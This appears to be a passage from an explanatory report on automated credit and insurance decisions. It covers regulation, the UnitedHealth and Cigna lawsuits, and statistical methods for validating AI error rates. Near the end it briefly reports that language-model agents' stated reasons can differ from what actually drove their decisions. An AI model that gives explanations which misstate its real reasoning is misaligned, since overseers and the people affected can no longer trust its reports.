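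A review on request costs much less than reviewing everything, but it also corrects fewer errors. Suppose a bank's software refuses 100,000 applications and 5,000 of these refusals are wrong. Suppose also that 10% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, along with 3% of the others. If a review costs $12 and catches 60% of errors:

| | Reviews | Cost | Wrong refusals corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
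| Review on request | 3,350 | $40,200 | 300 |
| Review of every refusal | 100,000 | $1,200,000 | 3,000 |

In this example, the bank gives every applicant the right to a review, but 94% of wrong refusals still stand. A bank that relies on such a right shouldn't assume that few complaints mean a low error rate.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems by use and classifies two financial uses as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a card-fraud model can still act alone without meeting the high-risk requirements. Loans to companies and pricing for car or home insurance also fall outside the two categories.

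For high-risk systems, the Act has two requirements that bear on error and unsupervised use.

**Accuracy.** The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number. The provider has to state the system's accuracy level and the measures used in the instructions. Unless the provider chooses measures that separate false approvals from false denials, a lender may learn that a scoring system is 90% accurate without learning how common each type of error is.

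**Oversight.** The Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The firm that uses the system has to assign this work to people with the necessary training and authority. Those people should also be aware of the temptation to rely too much on the system.

The AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan. For some biometric identification systems, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no similar rule for credit. Human-on-the-loop oversight could therefore be enough under the Act, though the lender would also have to comply with the GDPR and consumer credit law.

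The Act also entitles people to an explanation when a firm uses a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. Before using a high-risk credit or insurance system, the firm must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Systems already on the market by the application date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore run an old scoring system for years after a competitor's new one has to comply.

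### The UK, Singapore and Canada

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The change took effect in February 2026, and firms no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions. They can generally automate a significant decision, such as refusing an ordinary loan, if they tell the customer about it and let the customer respond, contest it and get a person to intervene afterwards. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data.

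The safeguards apply when a decision is made without "meaningful human involvement". As in the SCHUFA case, an employee's approval may not count as meaningful involvement if the employee signs whatever the software recommends.

The UK's guidance on models comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its five principles, in force since May 2024, cover how banks identify, govern, develop and independently validate models, and how they limit the damage from weak ones. The principles apply to banks that use their own models to calculate required capital, but not to insurers.

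The PRA's principles set no error limit, but the PRA expects a bank to make a senior manager responsible for its overall model risk management. It also suggests that banks consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that have a large effect on decisions. SR 26-2 excludes most such rules.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI in November 2025. The consultation ended in January 2026, and the draft gave firms 12 months to adapt once MAS issued a final version. The draft explicitly covered generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stronger controls, including human oversight. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's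 risk.

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Unlike SR 26-2, it includes AI in its definition of a model, and it applies to insurers as well as banks. A firm must give each model a risk rating and match its controls to that rating, but OSFI lets the firm decide what error rate is tolerable.

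In Canada, binding law on automated decisions depends partly on the province. In Quebec, a firm that makes a decision entirely by machine has to tell the person affected. If asked, it also has to give the main reasons and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

### The dispute over the US approach

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Bowman defends leaving generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2. She argues that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach. She also worries that smaller banks, which have fewer resources, could fall behind if guidance makes AI too hard to adopt.

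One argument for flexibility is technical. SR 11-7 assumed that a bank could examine a model before using it and would then know roughly how it behaved. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) argues that this is nearly impossible for tools whose suppliers update them continuously and whose users keep finding new applications. It adds that avoiding AI also has risks, because a bank that spends months validating a tool for finding security flaws may remain exposed to attackers who already use one.

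Critics accept that the old framework fitted poorly but object that nothing replaced it. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner, an independent reviewer and performance thresholds. When several agents pass work to one another, the first agent's mistake can spread to all of them, and it may be unclear who is accountable. The piece also notes that banks relied on badly wrong models before the 2008 crisis, with too little independent challenge.

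In September 2026, attorneys general warned Congress about the danger AI poses to the financial system, according to American Banker's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). But Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

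Although they take different sides, both opinion pieces say that banks remain responsible for the AI that SR 26-2 excludes and that examiners will ask about it. Neither settles whether examiners can do much about a bank's bad answer before something goes wrong.

The OCC and the FDIC have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, so that examinations focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

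I think the critics have the better argument, at least for agents. An agent with a rare but disastrous fault may cause no losses for years, and before it does, the only warning may be a missing test or an unclear limit on what it can do. An examiner who treats these as paperwork problems would miss the warning. The OCC's November framework helps because it directs examiners to such details, but it doesn't give them a standard to enforce.

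The focus on financial risk also does little to protect customers. Bowman says the Federal Reserve is prioritising problems that lead to a bank's failure. Wrongly refusing creditworthy applicants reduces a bank's profit but will rarely cause it to fail. Those applicants depend mainly on credit law, which entitles them to the reasons for a refusal but not to a correct decision.

Canada's and Singapore's approaches cover AI but let firms match controls to the risk, without a fixed error limit. This weakens the case for leaving AI out altogether. The US agencies could have done the same and may still do so. They are already revising their guidance on outside suppliers, which provide much of banks' AI, and in November they extended the comment period on the proposed revision.

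## Why do insurers face special limits on AI in claims and underwriting?

Insurers face special limits on AI because wrongly refusing a claim can do far more harm than wrongly paying one. A wrong refusal can leave a customer without treatment or a home, while a wrong payment costs the insurer a known sum. Several US states therefore let software approve requests for health care but require a clinician to make any decision to deny them. Underwriting has fewer rules of this kind, although its mistakes can affect whole groups of customers and take years to show up.

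### Automate approvals, review denials

An insurer that wrongly pays a $3,200 claim for a flooded kitchen can budget for the loss. But if it wrongly refuses to pay for rebuilding a burned-down house, the family may have nowhere to live, and a payment after a two-year dispute doesn't undo that. Wrongly refusing to cover medical care can be worse, because a patient who misses several weeks of rehabilitation may never walk as well again.

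The insurer bears little of this harm and may even save money on wrongful refusals if few customers appeal. In many US states, customers can sue an insurer that refused a claim in bad faith and win more than the claim was worth. But people who get health cover from a private employer usually can't, because the federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, generally limits them to the benefits they should have received, plus legal fees.

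Insurers commonly respond by letting software pay the claims it classifies as valid and having a person review the rest. Some invalid claims are then paid without human review, but no valid claim is denied without it.

Paying claims without human review costs insurers money in fraud and overpayment. Suppose software automatically pays 80,000 claims a year, averaging $500, and 2% of them are invalid. The insurer loses $800,000. Reviewing them all at $12 each would cost $960,000 and, if reviewers caught 60% of the invalid claims, save only $480,000, so automatic payment is cheaper. But once people learn which claims nobody checks, more of them may submit false ones, and full review would save money if more than 4% of claims were invalid. Checking a random sample of automatic payments discourages false claims and lets the insurer estimate how many claims are invalid.

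In a self-insured health plan, the employer pays for its workers' care and an insurer only handles the claims, so the employer bears the loss when the insurer wrongly approves one. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six employers are suing the insurer over claims it allegedly approved improperly in such plans, as well as over undisclosed fees. Whether or not software made those approvals, an insurer has less reason to check a claim when the employer pays for it.

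The policy also has a loophole, because an insurer could count a partial approval as an approval. If a doctor asks for 30 days in a nursing home and software approves 14, the patient is still denied 16 days of care.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known lawsuit over AI and insurance is about nursing-home stays of this kind and involves nH Predict, a program that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth since 2020. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to people over 65.

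The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. (Potter is a former Cigna executive and a prominent critic of health insurers.)

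The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of their predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who didn't. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The company also told reporters that only medical directors make coverage decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

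The judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question now is whether they did. If a program made the decisions instead, UnitedHealth could lose even if the program was usually right.

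The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what the company's AI review board found. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but doesn't by itself show that the additional denials were wrong.

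The case is still far from a verdict. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members, and she expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Both dates may slip, because in September the court told the parties to propose extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

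The same order let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs measure their loss by the price of their plans. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid because their premiums were meant to buy a review process that nH Predict replaced. On this theory, even a member whose claims UnitedHealth always paid may have lost money.

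### What the alleged 90% error rate measures

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. That figure is based on appeals, not a test of the program. The plaintiffs allege, "upon information and belief", that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies both figures and objects that the reversal rate seems to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, which is a different market from Medicare Advantage.

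Even if both figures were right, they would be little evidence about most denials. For every 100,000 denials, 200 people would appeal and 180 would win. The 99,800 denials that nobody appealed could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter reports that in 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care, patients appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. So insurers reversed roughly a tenth of all denials. But patients who appeal are probably not typical, since those with a strong case and a helpful doctor have more reason to try. The table shows two imaginary insurers that would both report a 12% appeal rate and an 80% reversal rate, assuming that appeals are always decided correctly.

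| Per 1,000 denials | Mostly strong cases appeal | Everyone is equally likely to appeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 96 | 96 |
| Correct denials | 800 | 200 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 24 | 24 |
| True error rate | 20% | 80% |

Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. An appeal may also reverse a refusal that was reasonable on the original file, because a doctor has since sent in a missing test result.

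Measuring the error rate of all denials requires a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed, with independent clinicians judging each case without knowing what the insurer decided. An estimate from a sample of 400 would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The inspector general of the US health department did something similar in a 2022 report on large Medicare Advantage insurers. Its reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. That is still a lot of patients, but it is far below the 90% reversal rate, which shows how much a reversal rate and an error rate can differ. The denials dated from June 2019, a month before UnitedHealth started using nH Predict, so the result can't show whether that program's denials were correct.

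To assess nH Predict itself, reviewers would have to judge how long each patient needed care and compare that with both the program's forecast and the insurer's decision. A sample of denials wouldn't be enough, because the program forecasts days of care and people may depart from its forecast. Comparing the forecasts with actual stays wouldn't work if the alleged 1% target existed, because patients would leave close to the predicted date when payment stopped. The forecast would then look accurate even if they needed another month. Reviewers would also need a sample of similar decisions that staff made without the program, to find out whether it made matters worse.

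### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx process raises a different question, about how much a person must review a claim to count as having decided it. The plaintiffs allege that PxDx flags treatments that don't match pre-set criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. They cite a ProPublica report that doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

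At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. At an assumed $100 an hour, a three-minute review would cost $5, which is affordable for most medical claims but adds up to $1.5 million for the two months.

Cigna called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how the process works and when Cigna uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx may well be a set of fixed rules and not AI in the usual sense, but the distinction makes no difference to a patient with an unpaid bill.

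Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the PxDx algorithm to make the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this argument. The judge held that the plan's wording doesn't let an algorithm make the decision just because a medical director "pushes the button", and concluded that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't be said to oversee the algorithm. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he hasn't found that Cigna's doctors actually worked this way.

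The ruling was also a partial win for Cigna. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the PxDx claims because Cigna's evidence showed that the process had never handled their requests. The remaining claims are for breach of fiduciary duty and violation of California's unfair competition law.

The case has reached the class-certification stage, and a parallel case, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to file for certification. In August the parties asked for two more weeks in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also notes that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. According to Potter,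 Humana, another large insurer, also faces a class action over nH Predict.

### Laws that require a person to deny care

California already had a law that only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and the PxDx plaintiffs rely on it. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies this principle to AI. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care based even partly on medical necessity. Because the ban covers delays and modifications, it also applies to partial approvals, but it doesn't stop software from approving care in full. A tool that helps with reviews must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and can't rely only on group data.

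Other states followed, with important differences in wording:

| Law | In force | Main rule for health insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, wholly or partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
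| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must individually review a denial based on medical necessity |

Nebraska's rule is probably the easiest to satisfy formally, because an insurer could add a brief human review and say that AI wasn't the sole basis for its decision. Arizona's law is meant to prevent this by requiring the medical director to exercise independent judgement. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so a dispute like the one over PxDx could happen under any of them.

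State laws also generally don't apply to self-insured employer plans, which cover most US workers who get health insurance through their employer, or to Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 would therefore not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California and the law had existed in 2022.

Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review a request before an insurer refuses all or part of it as medically unnecessary. Since 2024, the rules have also required insurers to base these decisions on the patient's individual circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare explained that year that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but can't end care based on the prediction alone.

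Attempts to go further have had mixed results. In April 2025 the same agency declined to adopt a proposal for additional AI safeguards in Medicare Advantage. A Florida bill to require human review of denials in all types of insurance, including home and auto, failed the same year, and lawmakers filed a new version for 2026. State AI laws in general also face federal opposition. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on them, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

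In January 2026, traditional Medicare began testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve care in advance. Clinicians have to make the denials, but the companies that run the reviews earn a share of the money Medicare saves on care it doesn't cover. Critics object that this rewards denials. Requiring a clinician doesn't remove that incentive if the clinician works for a company that profits from denials.

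### The insurers' case for automation

The volume of requests gives insurers a strong argument for automation. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval in 2023, by Potter's figures. At ten minutes each, those decisions would take more than 4,000 people working full time, and patients would have to wait. Software can approve a routine scan in seconds. It can also apply the same criteria to every patient, whereas two doctors may disagree about the same file.

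Insurers also have a financial incentive to use AI. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI*, reports that Cigna plans to automate and modernise its processes, among other measures. Lower costs could lead to lower premiums, but insurers may not pass the savings on.

Critics such as Potter worry that the savings come from refusing necessary care to people who are too ill to fight back. Consistency can also cause harm, because a program that underestimates how long patients with dementia need to recover from a broken hip will do so for every one of them, while some human reviewers would notice. Patients can't easily challenge a forecast they never see. The nH Predict complaint alleges that staff refused requests for the program's reports because they were proprietary, which UnitedHealth denies.

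Insurers' arguments for automation mostly support automatic approvals. A patient gains a lot from a fast approval but little from a fast denial, except the chance to appeal sooner. Software can still help with denials, for example by finding the relevant page of a medical record. But when much of the saving comes from doctors spending less time on each denial, insurers are saving money by reducing the review that protects patients.

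### Underwriting and pricing

Underwriting errors are harder to notice than wrongly refused claims. A customer who pays $200 too much for car insurance has no way to tell. The underwriting benchmark described earlier can't reveal such overcharges either, because it tested whether agents followed an insurer's guidelines, not whether the resulting prices were right.

An insurer can lose money even if its pricing model is right on average. Suppose 10,000 drivers ask for a quote, and each will cost the insurer $1,000 in claims. The model quotes half of them $900 and the other half $1,100, so its average error is zero. But customers compare prices. If 60% of drivers with the low quote buy a policy and only 20% of those with the high quote do, the insurer sells 3,000 policies at a loss of $100 each and 1,000 at a gain of $100 each. It loses $200,000, or $50 per policy, before any expenses.

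If a model can't distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones and charges them all the same price, the safe ones leave for a competitor that can. The insurer then has to raise its price for those who remain, which drives away the safest of them. This is called adverse selection, and because of it an insurer has to compare its pricing errors with its competitors' as well as with its own past errors.

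Errors can also fall mostly on one group. A model with little data on recent immigrants might overestimate their risk by 15% but be accurate for everyone else, which would hardly affect its overall accuracy. A model that isn't given customers' race can still discriminate by using something closely linked to it, such as postcode. A 2021 Colorado law therefore prohibits insurers from using outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Some laws also prohibit accurate distinctions. Since December 2012, EU insurers have had to charge men and women the same prices, although their risks often differ.

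Some mistakes take years to detect, especially in life insurance. Suppose an insurer replaces medical examinations with a model and sells 10,000 policies. The model predicts 10 deaths a year, but the true average is 12. Nobody would notice in a single year, because the number of deaths typically varies by about 3 through chance. After ten years there would have been about 120 deaths instead of the predicted 100, which is enough to raise serious doubts about the model. By then the insurer may have sold many more policies at the wrong price, and it usually can't raise the premiums on them. A car insurer, by contrast, can correct its prices at the next renewal.

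Even without AI, US insurers that sold long-term care cover in the 1980s and 1990s overestimated how many customers would give up their policies. In 2018 General Electric said it would need to add about $15 billion to its insurance reserves over seven years, largely because of old policies of this kind. An AI model that estimates a lifetime of risk from a few years of data could make a similar mistake, and a successful pilot wouldn't reveal it.

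### What insurance supervisors expect

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators' association, the NAIC, writes model documents that each state can adopt. It issued its model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. The bulletin says every insurer should have a written programme for managing AI in claims, underwriting, pricing and fraud detection, including systems from outside suppliers. Controls should depend on how much a decision could harm consumers and how far people are involved in making it. A system that refuses claims automatically would therefore need stronger controls than one that only approves them.

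The bulletin mostly explains how existing law applies to AI. State laws on unfair claims practices, for example, already require an insurer to investigate a claim reasonably before denying it, whether an employee or a program does the work.

The NAIC has developed a tool to help examiners check how insurers use AI, and twelve states began piloting it in early 2026. Examiners use it to ask an insurer how many AI systems it has and how many directly affect consumers, then how it governs them, and then for details of high-risk systems and their data.

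EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers the systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, which include most claims handling and the pricing of home and car insurance. Under the opinion, insurers should first assess the harm a system could do, then choose proportionate measures on fairness, data, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight and accuracy. The opinion adds no new legal duties but guides national supervisors in applying existing insurance law to AI.

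Neither the bulletin nor the opinion sets a maximum error rate or requires insurers to have independent experts re-examine a random sample of denials. An insurer could follow both and still not know how many of its denials are wrong. It could find out by having a few hundred files re-examined this way each year, at a small fraction of what UnitedHealth and Cigna must be spending on their lawsuits.

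## What evidence is needed before a firm relies on AI output?

Before a firm relies on AI output, it needs results from test cases like the ones the system will handle, and people who didn't build the system should judge those results. Showing that fewer than 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 test cases without a single error. Even then, the result holds only for the version the firm tested and for similar conditions.

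### How a bank validates a credit model

Banks developed their validation methods for statistical models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the US approach under SR 11-7, in which staff independent of the developers examined whether a model was conceptually sound, compared its output with what happened, and monitored it in use. SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, does not cover generative AI, but these steps are still the natural place to start.

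A bank first writes down the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that a car loan applicant will default within two years. This keeps the bank from using the model for decisions nobody has tested it on, such as mortgages.

Validators then check conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. They ask why each factor is in the model and where the data came from. They might find that the model treats people with no credit history as if they had a perfect one. This fault could easily go unnoticed in test results if few past applicants lacked a history.

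The validators need to be independent and to have the authority to delay a launch. A developer whose bonus depends on the launch has little reason to look hard for faults.

Next, the bank compares predictions with outcomes. Suppose it groups 3,500 past loans by the model's score:

| Predicted chance of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 43 |
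| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 54 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 81 |

Chance alone typically moves each of these counts by about 7, so only the third row shows a problem. If the bank's cutoff is near 10%, the model is least accurate where its score decides the most applications.

Validators also build or borrow a second model, often a simpler one, and run it on the same loans. If the simpler model predicts defaults equally well, the bank has little reason to accept one that is harder to explain. Validators can also examine any group of applicants for which the two models give different predictions.

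Finally, the bank repeats the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, its data or its use. Between changes, it can assume that the same application will get the same score.

### An error count with consequences

Validators' findings usually lead to a discussion, but under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, one kind of finding raises a bank's capital requirement.

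When a bank uses its own model for market risk, it estimates each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the exceptions, which are the days the bank lost more than its estimate, over the last 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model should have two or three. The last column shows the effect on a bank whose model would otherwise require $300 million of capital.

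| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Usual consequence | Capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0–4 | None | $300 million |
| Yellow | 5–9 | The requirement rises by 13–28% | $340–385 million |
| Red | 10 or more | The requirement rises by a third, and supervisors presume the model is faulty | $400 million |

The yellow zone exists because 250 days aren't enough to separate good models from bad ones. A correct model has an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions by chance alone. If losses exceed a model's estimates on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. Ten exceptions are much stronger evidence of a faulty model, since a correct one would produce that many or more in only about one in 4,000 250-day periods.

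An insurer could use the same scheme for AI claims decisions. If it tolerates a 1% error rate and has experts recheck 250 random decisions a month, it could carry on after up to four errors, check more cases after five to nine, and suspend the system after ten or more. The arithmetic is the same, so if the true error rate doubled to 2%, the insurer would also miss it in 44% of months, because the experts would find four or fewer errors.

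### How many clean cases a low error rate takes

If a system's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n cases in a row right is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, this is about 5%. So if a firm tests 3,000 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. In general, if a firm finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

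A firm can combine this with the break-even rule to work out how much testing it needs before it drops human review. The thresholds below are the earlier ones for a $12 review that catches 60% of errors.

| Loss per error | Highest tolerable error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | 5% | 60 | 95 |
| $3,200 | 0.63% | 480 | 760 |
| $15,000 | 0.13% | 2,250 | 3,560 |
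| $50,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 | 11,900 |

The number of test cases needed rises in proportion to the loss from an error, so a firm can justify automating decisions after an afternoon of testing if mistakes would lose little money, but may need months if they would lose a lot.

A test that allows no errors can also reject good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. To avoid rejecting such systems, a firm has to allow a few errors and test more cases. It should set both numbers before it starts, because otherwise it can keep testing until a lucky stretch brings the observed error rate down.

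In practice, tests are often much smaller. In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 generative AI systems, including some from banks. Most tests used a few hundred cases, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). A firm that finds no errors in 300 cases can claim only that the error rate is below 1%.

A guest article in the same report, by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, also contains an arithmetic error. It gives about 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses. The correct number is about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%.

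### What a clean test can miss

The 3/n rule assumes the cases are independent. If 3,000 test invoices come from ten suppliers, and each supplier uses one template, the firm has mostly tested ten templates. The software could still misread every invoice from a new supplier that uses a different template.

A random sample can miss errors in rare cases. Suppose 1 claim in 2,000 involves a serious injury, and the AI handles all of these badly. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain one or two on average, and 22% of such samples would contain none. The insurer would do better to collect 300 serious-injury claims and test the AI on them separately. If the AI got them all right, the insurer could put the error rate for this group below 1%. A random sample would need about 600,000 claims to show the same thing.

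Testing 3,000 cases in one day gives only one day's evidence about shared faults, such as the misread European amounts described earlier. Showing with 95% confidence that such a fault occurs on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 would take 3,000 fault-free working days, or about 12 years. A firm can't show that these faults won't happen, so it has to test whether it can detect and stop them.

Conditions also change after testing. A claims system that did well in a dry summer may have to handle claims from a large flood for the first time in November. People actively look for the payments a fraud model misses, so its success in an earlier test can itself cause its error rate to rise. The 3/n rule doesn't account for these changes because it applies only if new cases come from the same pool as the tested ones.

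### What generative AI breaks

Ren and colleagues write that the older controls assume that people can inspect the logic of a decision, that the firm's own books record the system's state, and that a validated version behaves the same way until someone deliberately changes it. Agents based on language models violate all three assumptions because their stated reasons can differ from what drove the decision, they may keep their own memory between sessions, and identical inputs can produce different decisions.

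A validator first has to decide what counts as an error. This is harder for a summary of a claim than for a prediction of default, which can be checked against what happened, because a summary can be accurate and still omit the one fact that matters. Standard measures can also be ambiguous. The AI Verify Foundation notes that some measures of "faithfulness" check whether the source supports a statement, while others check only that the source doesn't contradict it. A summary that mentions an invented police report could fail the first check and pass the second.

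Suppliers can also change a model after a bank has validated it. Fintech News Singapore gives the example of a patch that a supplier installs automatically, without the firm's knowledge, under a contract that doesn't mention such changes. A bank can reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version and rerunning a standard set of tests before it accepts a new one. If the supplier won't offer a fixed version, the bank has to run the tests on a schedule and accept that it may discover changes late.

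Some tests are too easy because the model has already seen the outcomes in its training data. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling it to ignore later knowledge didn't help. Another study, *Profit Mirage*, found that the Sharpe ratios of AI trading agents, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51–62% once the test period moved past the end of the models' training data. A bank that tests a language model on old loans or old markets may therefore be testing the model's memory. Recent private files make a safer test, as long as the model's supplier hasn't trained on them.

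Recent files often lack a known outcome. If a bank approved a two-year loan last month, it can't yet tell whether approval was a mistake. It can ask experts whether they would have approved the loan, or watch for early signs such as a missed first payment, but neither can establish whether the borrower will repay. By the time the bank finds out, the supplier may have replaced the model.

These difficulties have led to a dispute about whether validation still makes sense. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma argues that banks should classify both a generative AI system and the applications built on it as models and validate them formally before use, but concedes that the underlying foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. The two positions are compatible if the bank validates its own application. It can't inspect how a supplier's model learned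 to read payslips, but it can give the finished system 3,000 payslips and count the mistakes. US examiners may well ask about this validation, since the OCC's November framework (2026) covers independent challenge and the extension of model risk management to AI.

### Expert-graded tests and AI graders

When a firm has no list of past outcomes to check against, it usually uses a set of test cases graded by experts. The experts decide what a good answer contains, mark the mistakes that make an answer unacceptable, and grade the system's output without knowing who or what produced it. This is slow, since grading 3,000 claim summaries at 20 minutes each takes 1,000 hours.

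Thirteen of the 17 firms in the Singapore pilot had trouble finding test cases, and many used invented or altered ones. For example, testers of an anti-money-laundering assistant altered 100 ordinary queries to include missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors. Such cases help find weaknesses, but they don't give an error rate for real work because nobody knows how often real files have the same defects.

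Firms often use a second AI model to grade more outputs than experts can. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking* (2025) describes a bank's tests of over a thousand outputs. Language models created test data and graded the results, alongside expert reviews. Most testers in the Singapore pilot also used AI graders.

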